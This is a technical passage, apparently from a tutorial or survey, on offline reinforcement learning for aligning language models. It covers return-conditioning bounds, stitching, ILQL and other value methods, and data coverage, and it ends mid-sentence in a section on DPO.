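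Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested a similar case, a choice between a guaranteed reward of 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One gamble sometimes pays exactly 1, so a model asked for a reward of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

In the joke example, a request for 4 would also have worked with the original ratings, but sometimes no target works. Suppose a good answer pleases 90% of users but makes up only 10% of the log, while a poor answer pleases 10% and makes up the other 90%. Each accounts for half of the thumbs-up ratings, so a model asked for a thumbs-up gives the poor answer half the time. Asked for a thumbs-down, it gives the poor answer even more often. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment with 1,000 logged choices in *Dichotomy of Control*, and both return-conditioning and filtering chose the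 two options about equally often.

For alignment, this second result isn't necessarily a mistake. It is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1$ and the log-probability of a thumbs-up as the reward, so the poor answer remains likely because the reference model gave it a high probability. In the joke example, by contrast, the model replaces a good, common answer with a worse one.

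### Three conditions for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on how far the achieved return can fall short of the target. They consider episodes of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them. The program gives the model a target $f(s)$ in each state $s$, and the bound depends on three conditions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns the target return with a probability of at least $\alpha$.
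- **Near-determinism.** For each state and action there is one usual reward and one usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most $\epsilon$.
- **A consistent target.** The target falls by each reward received, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$, where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state.

If $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return that the model achieves and $s_1$ is the starting state, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

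When $\epsilon = 0$, the right-hand side is zero, so the model obtains the return the user requests. If that is the best achievable return and the log contains it, the model is optimal.

At every step, the model multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for an action by the chance of reaching the target after that action, divided by the chance before it. In a deterministic environment, the chance after one action equals the chance before the next, so the intermediate chances cancel over the episode. The model therefore produces each successful episode with the behaviour policy's probability for that episode divided by the overall chance of reaching the target, and it never produces an episode that misses the target.

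The calculation divides by zero if there is no coverage. If the target is inconsistent, the probabilities no longer cancel. For example, a model that has already earned 4 of the 5 points requested, but still receives the target 5, will imitate episodes that earned another 5 from there. Randomness also prevents the cancellation, because the logged successes include lucky outcomes that the model cannot reproduce by choosing the same actions. The error is at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 1)$ per step. It accumulates over $H$ steps, and missing the target can lower the return by up to $H$ points, which gives the factor $H^2$. Random changes to the return while the model is running add at most another $\epsilon H^2$.

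The ratio $\epsilon/\alpha$ matters most. If one reward in 1,000 is a fluke, and one episode in 1,000 earns the target, every example of success could be a fluke. In the joke example, rescaling the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 gives $\epsilon = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $H = 1$. The bound is then 2.4, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall cannot exceed 1. The actual shortfall is 0.8. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with similar small examples that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

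### Which of these conditions does text meet?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested their theory on simulated physical tasks, so applying it to language models is an inference. For a single response, appending a token always has the same result, and a fixed reward model always gives the same text the same score. This makes $\epsilon$ zero, so luck is not a problem.

Asking for a high reward can fail when the training data don't include that reward for every starting state. For a language model, each prompt is a starting state. A score of 5 may be common for easy questions and absent for hard ones, so a single target for all prompts can be realistic for some and impossible for others. Labels that compare a response with others to the same prompt reduce this problem.

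The bound also applies only to the measured score, not to true quality. If a reward model always gives confident nonsense a score of 5, a model asked for a 5 can reliably produce it.

Single human ratings are random because they depend partly on who gives them, as the agreement rates of about 70% between annotators show. A model that writes reviews can introduce the same kind of randomness if it samples its comments. In longer conversations, the next state also depends on the user, and Paster and colleagues list having a conversation among the tasks that are random in practice. Tool results can be random too, as with a web search, although a command that lists the files in a fixed folder is nearly deterministic. A high total reward in a log of such interactions may come from a helpful user or a lucky search result.

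### Labels that average out the luck

Averaging was easy in the joke example because the log contained the same answer many times. In most logs, no two episodes are identical, so Paster and colleagues train a network to group similar ones. Their method, ESPER, rewards groupings that help predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help a second network predict the environment's next state. The groups should therefore reflect what the agent did rather than chance events in the environment. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains a return-conditioned model as usual.

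The experiments compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with CQL, the value-based method from the earlier Atari and robot tests. The tasks were the gambling problem, Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048. The best possible average reward on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
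| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the decision transformer is doubtful, because Paster and colleagues elsewhere report a best average of 0.2 for it. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not help the decision transformer, as the theory predicts when luck causes the problem.

Yang and colleagues point out that ESPER does not account for random rewards, because its groups must not reveal the next state but can still reveal that an episode received a lucky reward. For a single response with a human rating, the only luck is in the reward. Their method replaces the return with a learned code for the rest of the episode, and trains the code to contain no information about future rewards or states beyond what the history and the current action already give. When the model is used, the method samples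 many codes, predicts the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest prediction. They prove that, with perfect training, the policy's average return equals the prediction. In their thumbs-up-style experiment, the method came close to the best possible result.

Reward models already give language-model developers a simpler way to average human feedback. A reward model trained to predict ratings with a squared-error loss learns the expected rating of a text, so it would score the joke near 1.8. One trained on preference pairs would also rank the joke below the plain answer. If the joke wins 20% of their comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 1.39 lower. Replacing single human ratings with a reward model's scores before return-conditioned training should therefore remove much of the luck, but it would also add the reward model's own errors.

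### When success is too rare to learn from

Even without randomness in the environment, asking for a high reward may fail unless the log is impossibly large. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two routes. On the good route, the rewarded action earns 1 point per step, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. On the poor route, the rewarded action earns half a point per step, and the behaviour policy takes it 50% of the time. Earning 3 points takes three rewarded actions in a row on the good route (a probability of about 0.001) or six on the poor route (about 0.016). A model asked for 3 points therefore usually takes the poor route.

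The same holds for every whole number of points below $H/2$. Only a return above $H/2$ identifies the good route, since the poor one can't yield that much, and it takes roughly $10^{H/2}$ logged episodes to see such a return. For a 20-step task, that is 10 billion episodes. A method that learns from individual steps needs far fewer, because one in ten steps on the good route shows the rewarded action.

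Long chains of reasoning may have a similar problem. If a model gets each step of a proof right 80% of the time, independently, about 1% of its 20-step proofs will be entirely correct, but only about one in 650,000 of its 60-step proofs will be. If each proof is labeled only as a whole, there will be almost no successful 60-step proofs to imitate.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested this with neural networks, on a simulated point that moves around a plane with a goal in the middle. The log came from a random walk biased towards the top right. When a wide ring around the goal subtracted points, nearly every walk that reached the goal lost more than it gained, and the return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. The models did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal. Denser rewards, such as a score for each step of a proof, might help language models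 in the same way.

Filtering depends on rare successes as much as return-conditioning does. Its theoretical guarantee is nearly the same, except that it learns only from the episodes it keeps. Return-conditioning also learns from the failures, but it has to learn a more complicated function that gives the right action for every possible return.

### Combining good parts of different episodes

Stitching means combining good parts of different logged episodes into one that is better than any of them. Suppose a log contains two kinds of technical-support chat. In the first, the user reports a crash without the error message. The assistant asks for the message in half of these chats and guesses in the other half, but it always suggests the wrong fix, so every chat is rated 0. In the second, the user includes the error message from the start, the assistant suggests the right fix, and the chat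 is rated 1. The best policy for the first kind of user is to ask for the message and then suggest the right fix. But asking and guessing are both always labeled 0, so the labels provide no reason to ask.

This follows the structure of an example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who also tested two stitching tasks with the moving point. On the easier one, a return-conditioned network that saw only the current position did almost as well as value-based methods. The decision transformer failed completely because it also saw the earlier positions, and no logged episode with the same beginning had reached the goal. On the harder one, where the log included many episodes that moved in the wrong direction from the start, both models failed.

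Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, proved that this failure can occur even in a deterministic environment where the log contains every action in every state. They constructed two tasks that have different rewards but produce exactly the same states, actions and returns-to-go. No method that uses only these data can distinguish the two tasks, so any such method must fail on at least one. Their result for decision transformers is less general, because it assumes that a model given an unfamiliar history mixes the behaviour of the logged episodes.

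Two routes through a maze can cross at the same position, but two conversations that have diverged can never reach the same state again, because a language model's state is the entire text so far. Stitching in text therefore depends on generalisation. In the support example, a pre-trained model might well recognise the error message in either kind of chat and suggest the right fix, but the labels would still give it no reason to ask for the message first. The small networks in these experiments had no pre-training, so their failures are weak evidence about how often a language model would recognise the message and suggest the fix.

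One remedy is to correct the labels. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) uses CQL to learn a deliberately low estimate of the best return available from each state. According to the survey *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022), the method raises a logged return-to-go only if it is below this estimate, then updates the earlier labels in the episode to match. In the support example, having the error message makes a rating of 1 possible, so a good value function would raise the label for asking from 0 towards 1. The survey reports good results on all the maze and robot tasks tested, whereas Q-learning and the plain decision transformer each did poorly on some. But the correction is only as good as the value function, so the method also faces the difficulties of learning one.

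Zhou and colleagues instead add new episodes to the data. They train one network to imitate the behaviour policy and another to predict how the environment responds, then use the two together to simulate episodes. They keep those whose predicted return exceeds the best in the log, and train a return-conditioned model on them. In a maze where the best logged episode scored 71.8, this method averaged 91.5, against 57.2 for the decision transformer and 54.0 for imitating the best tenth of the log. On three robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 48%, 51% and 68% of the time, against 7%, 38% and 61% for plain imitation and 0% on all three for the decision transformer. Making the method work in random environments remains an open problem.

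For a single response, the method doesn't need a network to predict the environment, because the result of adding a token is already known. It would then sample new responses, score them with a reward model and train on the best, which is no longer offline training. For conversations, it would also need a simulated user.

### Targets beyond the data

Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5.0, far above the log's usual maximum of about 2.5. They had divided the scores by their standard deviation, so this target was five standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one response in 3.5 million would reach it, but the log had only about 100,000 responses. The true distribution may have had a longer tail, but $\alpha$ was tiny at best, and the bound gives no guarantee for such a target.

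The model's output then depends on how it generalises from other numbers. It might extend the trend and write a better response than any in the log, treat 5.0 as another high score and write the kind of response that earned 2.5, or behave unpredictably because it has never seen the label. Pre-training makes the first two more plausible than they would be for a network trained only on game scores, because the pre-training text includes many numerical ratings and rankings. But knowing that 5 is more than 2.5 isn't enough to work out what a better response would contain.

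Hu and colleagues say that a target of 5.0 is better than one within the usual range, but give no numbers to support this. In their time-management example, the model wrote a helpful list when the target was 5, which fits both of the first two explanations. It wrote an unrelated line about Python when the target was −5, which could mean that it was imitating the worst logged responses or that it had stopped making sense.

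A sweep over targets would help to separate these explanations. The developer requests a range of scores, including some higher than any in the log, and plots the average score achieved against the score requested. If the curve keeps rising after 2.5, the model is extrapolating. If it flattens, higher targets have no effect, and if it falls, they make the results worse. Hu and colleagues already had the reward model needed to score the results. Human ratings would also help, because a rising score at extreme targets could also be over-optimisation.

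Paster and colleagues tested a range of targets on their games. On 2048, the decision transformer won about 60% of the time at best, even when the target was a guaranteed win. Changing ESPER's target moved its win rate between about 30% and 80%, and the win rate was usually close to the target when the target was within the range of its training labels. Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave one of their models targets of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 times the maximum return, but reported only the best result for each task, so their results don't show whether the other targets hurt performance.

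The most direct remedy is to try the high target and train on the result. The online decision transformer, a 2022 method, runs the model with a high target return, records the return it gets, and trains on the new episode with that lower number as its label. This corrects the model where it wrongly associates actions with a high return, but it may not show which actions would earn one. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier findings that the method does poorly when the original log is of medium or low quality. To improve, the model needs to learn how changing its actions would change the return, but the method's loss teaches it how actions vary with the target.

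Luo and Zhu therefore use GRPO and PPO, but found that relabelling makes both unstable. Suppose that the model chose an action with probability 0.5 when asked for 5 points, but earned only 2. After relabelling, the algorithm treats the action as if the model had chosen it when asked for 2 points, with a probability of, say, 0.05. If the policy hasn't changed since, the importance weight is 0.05/0.05 = 1. The correct weight is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the action gets ten times the weight it should. Keeping the original target removes the error. Luo and Zhu report that their method, which includes this change and several others, such as comparing short segments that start from the same state, gets better results than earlier online decision transformers on simulated robots.

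The same distinction applies to language models that combine conditioning with online training. The comment-trained model could safely replace a requested comment with the one its answer received, because it trained with a plain likelihood loss. A method that uses reward tokens inside GRPO should keep the token the model was given when it wrote the response, even if the response scored poorly.

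## Can value functions learned from logs do better?

In the technical-support example, every assistant that asked for the error message went on to suggest the wrong fix, so conditioning a model on a high return would not lead it to ask. A value function can favor asking because it can rate an action by the best outcome that could follow, even if a worse one followed in the log.

### Values and backups

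The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total reward to expect from that state onwards. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the total to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Both depend on the policy that chooses the later actions. For the best possible policy, action values satisfy the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, usually 1 or just below. Q-learning turns this equation into a training rule. For each logged step, it computes the right-hand side from its current estimates and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the result. This update is called a Bellman backup, and using one estimate as the target for another is called bootstrapping.

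Each turn of the support chat is one action here, and $\gamma = 1$. In some chats the user included the error message at the start, and from these the network learns that the right fix is worth 1 once the message is known. In the other chats the assistant asked for the message. Backing up that turn adds an immediate reward of 0 to the best next action's value of 1, so asking is worth 1. Guessing without the message is still worth 0. The resulting policy asks for the message and then suggests the right fix, although no logged chat contains both. This works only if the network generalises the value of the fix from one kind of chat to the other.

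Taking the maximum in the backup can change which action the policy chooses. Suppose only 20% of the fixes suggested after the message was known were right, and 30% of the guesses worked. If the backup averaged over the logged actions instead of using the best one, asking would be worth 0.2 and guessing 0.3, so the policy would guess. Methods that use this average are called single-step, because they estimate how well the behaviour policy does after each action and improve on it once.

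### How the maximum inflates values

The maximum also causes the main difficulty of offline Q-learning. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, explain that when estimates are noisy, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate. An online agent corrects the estimate when it tries the overrated action and gets a lower reward than expected, but an offline agent never tries the action, so the error stays.

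Language makes this overestimation worse because there are so many actions. Suppose every action is worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 8 actions, as in a typical video game, the highest estimate averages about 0.14. With the 20,000 tokens in Jaques and colleagues' vocabulary, it averages about 0.4. Backups then pass the error on to earlier tokens. If each step adds another 0.4, the first token of a 20-token reply appears to be worth about 8 instead of 0.

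The errors can also grow faster than this. Che describes a theorem about tasks in which every policy's value is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and the log covers all of those features. These conditions would be enough for supervised learning, but some offline tasks with $H$ steps still need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples, or roughly $10^{14}$ for 10 features and 20 steps. One source of error is that the network may be unable to represent its own bootstrapped targets, which more data does not fix. A larger network does not necessarily help either, since each new function it can represent produces another target to fit. Return-conditioning and filtering avoid the problem because they never bootstrap.

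The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the value estimates for actions that rarely appear in the log. One simple version trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates. Che notes that the lower estimate equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them. The deduction therefore grows with the gap. For estimates of 3 and 1, the result is 2 − 1 = 1.

### Learning from how users react

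Jaques and colleagues applied offline Q-learning to open-ended chat before most of today's alignment methods existed. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), they explain that they worked offline because a model that learns from people must be tested before it is deployed. They put more than 40 small dialogue models online, let people talk to them, and kept 45,179 pairs of user input and model response. Users could vote on responses, but few did so often. The researchers therefore computed rewards from the conversation itself, such as whether the user's next message was cheerful or contained laughter. They tried 30 such measures and kept those that were higher for upvoted responses than for downvoted ones, which ruled out conversation length.

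To keep values realistic, they penalised departures from a pre-trained language model $p$. Each token's reward becomes

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which adds up over a conversation to the KL-penalised objective divided by $\beta$. One version of the method also replaces the hard maximum with a soft one:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

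Suppose $\beta = 1$, all sensible tokens are worth 0, and the network wrongly assigns a value of 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million. The hard maximum is 5, but the soft maximum is about 0.00015 because it weights each token by its probability under the language model. To make the estimates more pessimistic, Jaques and colleagues computed each future value several times, switching off random parts of the network, and used the lowest result.

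They then asked 80 new people to chat with the models and rate them on five 7-point scales. The last column below shows the reactions the models were trained to produce, in standard deviations from the average.

| Model | Total rating (out of 35) | Diversity (out of 7) | Measured user reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model before reinforcement learning | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| KL penalty, hard maximum | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
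| KL penalty, soft maximum | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |
| Q-learning limited to likely tokens | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |

Plain Q-learning produced a bot that asked only questions, many of them incoherent, because questions earned a reward. The KL penalty clearly helped, but every trained model got a lower total rating than the model without reinforcement learning. Users laughed more and replied more cheerfully to the two models with the KL penalty but rated them lower, which looks like over-optimisation. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small log led the models to repeat a few topics that had gone well. When they trained separate models on one reward each, the model rewarded for avoiding repetition scored highest, at 15.48.

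### Implicit language Q-learning

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) avoids taking a maximum over unlogged tokens. Its method, ILQL, trains one transformer to imitate the log, as a model of the behaviour policy $\pi_\mu$. A second transformer takes the text so far, $h$, and outputs a state value $V(h)$ and an action value $Q(h,a)$ for every possible next token $a$.

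The action values learn from ordinary backups, with the next state's value in place of the maximum:

$$\big(r + \gamma V(h') - Q(h,a)\big)^2.$$

The state values learn from an expectile loss. If $u = Q(h,a) - V(h)$ for a logged token $a$, the loss is

$$L_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\,u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0, \\ (1-\tau)\,u^2 & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ both sides count equally and $V$ settles at the average value of the logged tokens, which is single-step learning. A higher $\tau$ makes underestimates more costly than overestimates, so $V$ moves towards the best logged token. In the support example with a fifth of the fixes right, the value of knowing the error message is

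$$V = \frac{0.2\,\tau}{0.2\,\tau + 0.8\,(1-\tau)},$$

or 0.20 for $\tau = 0.5$, 0.37 for 0.7 and 0.69 for 0.9. Guessing is worth 0.3, so by $\tau = 0.7$ the policy already prefers to ask. No unlogged action enters the calculation. Lucky ratings do little harm either, because the squared loss on $Q$ averages over them before the expectile favours the better actions.

Unlogged tokens come back in when the model writes. The imitation model gives every token some probability, and nothing so far has trained $Q$ on the tokens that never occur in the log. ILQL therefore adds a conservatism term:

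$$-\alpha \log \frac{\exp Q(h,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(h,a')}.$$

This is the ordinary language-modelling loss with action values as the token scores. It raises the value of the logged token relative to all the others. Snell and colleagues set $\alpha$ by hand, from 0.0001 to 1 depending on the task.

To generate text, ILQL adjusts the imitation model's probabilities at each token:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_\mu(a \mid h)\,\exp\big(b\,[Q(h,a) - V(h)]\big).$$

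In other words, it adds $b(Q-V)$ to each token's log-probability and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Snell and colleagues call this multiplier $\beta$, but I use $b$ because it corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the KL-penalised objective. $V(h)$ is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels in the rescaling and only differences in $Q$ matter. For example, if a token with $Q = 1$ has a probability of 0.2 and all other tokens have $Q = 0$, its probability rises to 0.40 with $b = 1$ and to 0.93 with $b = 4$.

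Users can change $b$ without retraining. Raising it makes the text follow the learned values more closely but also makes it less varied. In a small study on Reddit replies, raters judged the output at $b = 4$ more diverse than the output at $b = 32$ in 282 of 289 comparisons.

### Comparing value learning, conditioning and filtering

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL with GPT-2 small on three kinds of task. The first was Wordle, where a player has six attempts to find a five-letter word and loses a point for each wrong guess. They built one log to resemble the support example. A strong strategy produced 9% of the games, another 45.5% began the same way but then repeated their opening guesses, and the rest came from a mediocre strategy. The strong strategy's opening was therefore usually followed by a bad ending. Single-step values were usually higher for the mediocre strategy's opening, while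 ILQL's values were usually higher for the strong strategy's opening.

The difference was much smaller on 214,930 games reconstructed from tweets, a dataset that wasn't designed to require repeated backups. ILQL averaged −2.13, single-step learning −2.23, filtering −2.38 and plain imitation −2.61, so repeated backups saved a tenth of a guess per game.

In the second task, the model asks questions about a hidden picture and loses a point for each turn until a simulator can identify the picture well enough. Under the standard reward, imitation scored −5.25, ILQL −5.21 and filtering −5.07. These differences are well within the margin of error, because the people in the log already asked good questions. Snell and colleagues then subtracted 2 points whenever the answer was just "yes" or "no". The log was full of yes-or-no questions, so imitating it no longer worked well. For each method they tried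 several settings and reported the best. The last column gives the standard deviation of the score across those settings.

| Method | Score with the yes/no penalty | Variation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| Single-step values | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| Decision transformer | −6.70 | 1.15 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Filtering | −7.48 | 0.72 |
| Jaques and colleagues' soft Q-learning | −10.05 | 0.60 |
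| Imitation | −10.85 | – |

ILQL beat the decision transformer by 1.13 points, and the decision transformer beat filtering by 0.78. But single-step values account for 4.94 of the 5.28 points (94%) that ILQL gained over imitation. Under a stricter penalty that also covered answers such as "I can't tell", the share was a similar 88%. Most of the benefit came from estimating values and using them to choose tokens, and the repeated improvement that makes stitching possible added relatively little.

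The way the values are used matters almost as much. Snell and colleagues also used ILQL's values, after they had been learned, as exponential weights in training, as in reward-weighted regression. The best score was −5.96, but the variation across settings rose to 2.82, six times that of ILQL's own decoding. They attribute this to noisy gradients from the weights, which may also help explain why weighting has done poorly in other language experiments. CHAI, an older method that estimates the value of whole utterances and picks the best of several samples, matched ILQL's score but took 12 seconds per dialogue instead of 5.

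These comparisons are limited because a simulator answered the questions, the model was small even for 2022, and Snell and colleagues adapted the competing methods themselves. Their soft Q-learning baseline was unstable and often produced incomprehensible text, though they say more careful tuning might have improved it.

### When the reward comes once

Snell and colleagues' third task is closest to ordinary alignment. The model reads a Reddit post and writes one reply, which receives one reward. An automatic filter scored replies 0 if they were harmless, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if toxic. Imitation averaged −3.51 and filtering −0.74, while ILQL and single-step values both averaged 0. To test the effect of luck, the researchers randomly relabelled the moderately toxic comments in the log as either harmless or toxic. Filtering dropped to −1.61 because it now imitated some of the moderately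 toxic comments. Both value methods stayed at 0, since a comment with an even chance of scoring 0 or −10 averages −5. Ratings from a survey of 41 people agreed well with the automatic scores.

A second reward, for replies likely to be upvoted, gave a less tidy result. A separate classifier graded each reply as 0 or 10.

| Method | Trained on real upvotes | Trained on the classifier's labels |
|---|---|---|
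| ILQL | 9.83 | 10.00 |
| Single-step values | 6.23 | 10.00 |
| Filtering | 7.06 | 7.86 |
| Imitation | 4.87 | 4.87 |

Stitching is unlikely to explain the large gap between ILQL and single-step values on real upvotes, because ILQL used $\tau = 0.6$, which gives value estimates barely above the average. The near-perfect scores also do not show that the replies were good. Snell and colleagues mention that many were short phrases such as "Thank you", and that human raters could not reliably judge which replies would be popular.

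For a single response, theory suggests that the maximum is unnecessary. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, start from the soft value used by Jaques and colleagues, with the reference model in the role of $p$. Adding a token has a certain result and the reward comes only at the end, so with $\gamma = 1$ the value of a token is simply the value of the text that includes it. Putting this into the soft-value formula and taking exponentials gives

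$$\exp\big(V(s_t)/\beta\big) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(V(s_{t+1})/\beta\big)\Big].$$

Apply the same step to the next token, and the next, until the response ends. The values in between disappear and leave

$$V(s_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\Big|\,s_t\Big].$$

The value of a partial response is therefore an average over the ways the reference model might finish it. If the logged responses came from the reference model, a network can learn $\exp(V/\beta)$ by predicting $\exp(r/\beta)$ from the text so far, with no bootstrapping. Dividing each token's value by $\beta$ and adding it to the reference model's log-probabilities then gives exactly $\pi^*$, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

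The toy prompt shows how the choice of average affects the policy. As before, responses A and D begin with "Yes", B and C begin with "No", and $\beta = 1$. Each row below uses a different value for the first token and the true rewards for the rest.

| Value of the first token | "Yes" | "No" | Chance of writing "Yes" | Mean reward | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.27 | 1.33 | 0.30 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
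| Soft value | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.44 | 1.76 | 1.23 |
| Highest reward | 3 | 2 | 0.77 | 1.90 | 1.01 |

The average undervalues "Yes" because it gives little weight to the rare but excellent D, while the maximum overvalues "Yes" because it doesn't account for how unlikely the reference model is to write D. The average is the easiest of the three to learn, and it comes close to the optimum here.

PITA uses a small guidance model to steer a larger, frozen language model. The guidance model learns from comparisons between a sampled continuation and the continuation that the reference model considers most likely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between the two can be computed from the probability that one beats the other, so PITA needs no separate reward model. It collects new comparisons during training, so it is not an offline method, but the formula applies equally to logged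 comparisons. Bobbili and colleagues report that PITA performed about as well as a similar method given the true reward, and better than one that first learned a reward model.

In practice, PITA predicts the average chance of winning and treats it as the chance for every continuation. Suppose a partial response is equally likely to lead to an answer that wins 50% of the time or one that wins 95% of the time. The exact formula with $\beta = 1$ averages the odds of winning, 1 and 19, to get 10. The average chance of winning is 72.5%, which corresponds to odds of only 2.6. The shortcut therefore undervalues partial responses that occasionally lead to a very good answer, much as the average does in the table.

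### Reward models as value functions

A standard reward model scores only complete responses, and its output partway through a response is close to noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains the model to predict its own final score at every token, using only ordinary preference pairs. One extra loss compares each prediction with the final score, called a Monte Carlo target. The other compares it with the prediction at the next token, a bootstrapped target without a maximum. The trained model estimates the average final score, as in the first row of the toy table.

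Nikulkov tested whether the models could identify the better of two responses after reading only the first half of each.

| Base model | Standard, half read | With the extra losses, half read | Standard, fully read | With the extra losses, fully read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

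The gain at the halfway point is large, and accuracy on complete responses does not fall. In one example, the model lists the Fibonacci numbers and writes 10 where 8 belongs, and the predicted score drops sharply at that token. A single score for the whole response does not provide this kind of credit assignment.

Finding errors in long solutions remains difficult. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first mistake in a mathematical argument, an 8-billion-parameter version trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 44.9 out of 100, compared with 43.2 for the best comparable method. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for each step scored 78.3, but it is unknown how much of that lead is due to its size.

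Nikulkov used these values in online training with PPO. One network served as both reward model and value function, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19% with no loss of quality. A value function learned from a log can therefore be useful even to a developer who then trains online.

### Why alignment has made less use of value methods

Much alignment data consists of one response per prompt and one judgement on it, so there are no separate conversations to stitch together. DPO or DRO can aim for the same optimum without estimating a value at every token. ILQL also requires three transformers in training, roughly doubles the training time, and needs two transformers to generate text. DPO adds computation only during training, whereas steering with values requires running a second model on every request. Building the values into the policy would remove the need for that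 model, but the attempt to do so with exponential weights was less reliable. A small guidance model such as PITA's is a compromise that takes less computation.

The case for value methods is stronger when an assistant acts over several turns. Asking a question or searching a folder may earn no reward by itself, and may help only if a later action uses the result well. Stitching may also work better on logs of software agents than on open conversation, because two runs with different text can leave the same files in the same state. A network that treats those states as the same could learn from one run how to finish the other.

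Early results still give reason for caution about how well these methods work with real users. Snell and colleagues' multi-turn tests used games and a simulated partner. When Jaques and colleagues asked people to judge whole conversations, people preferred the model that had not been trained on learned values. Nikulkov points out that the value of a partial response depends on which policy finishes it. A log shows how well the old policy continued from each point, but a different action may be worth taking under a better policy.

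## What goes wrong when the data do not cover what the trained model writes?

An offline method must estimate the quality of responses missing from its data, and training tends to shift probability towards those it overestimates. Coverage measures how much a policy depends on these estimates.

### Three kinds of coverage

Theorists measure coverage with the importance weight, the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the behaviour policy's. They use either the largest ratio over all responses or the average over the policy's own responses:

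$$C_{\max}^{\pi} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right].$$

For the toy prompt, with the reference model as the behaviour policy, the values are as follows.

| Policy | Largest ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 1 |
| Always A | 2 | 2 |
| Optimum $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 1$ | 5.9 | 2.6 |
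| Always D | 20 | 20 |

The average ratio limits the damage that errors in a reward model can do. Let $e(x,y)$ be the model's error on a response and $\varepsilon$ the root-mean-square error on responses from $\mu$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^2\big]} = \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon.$$

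If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average error is at most 0.16 under $\pi^*$ and at most 0.45 under a policy that always answers D.

Theoretical guarantees differ in which policies must have a small ratio:

- **Global coverage** requires it of every policy.
- **Local coverage** requires it of every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference model.
- **Single-policy coverage** requires it of one good policy.

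Global coverage, taken literally, is unattainable because the data would have to cover every policy, including one that always gives the rarest response. With $10^{470}$ possible responses, the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$. Single-policy coverage only requires the log's source to have a reasonable chance of producing what a good policy would write.

### What DPO leaves undetermined

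Suppose that the log for the toy prompt compares only A and B, and that annotators prefer B 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's best margin is 1, so

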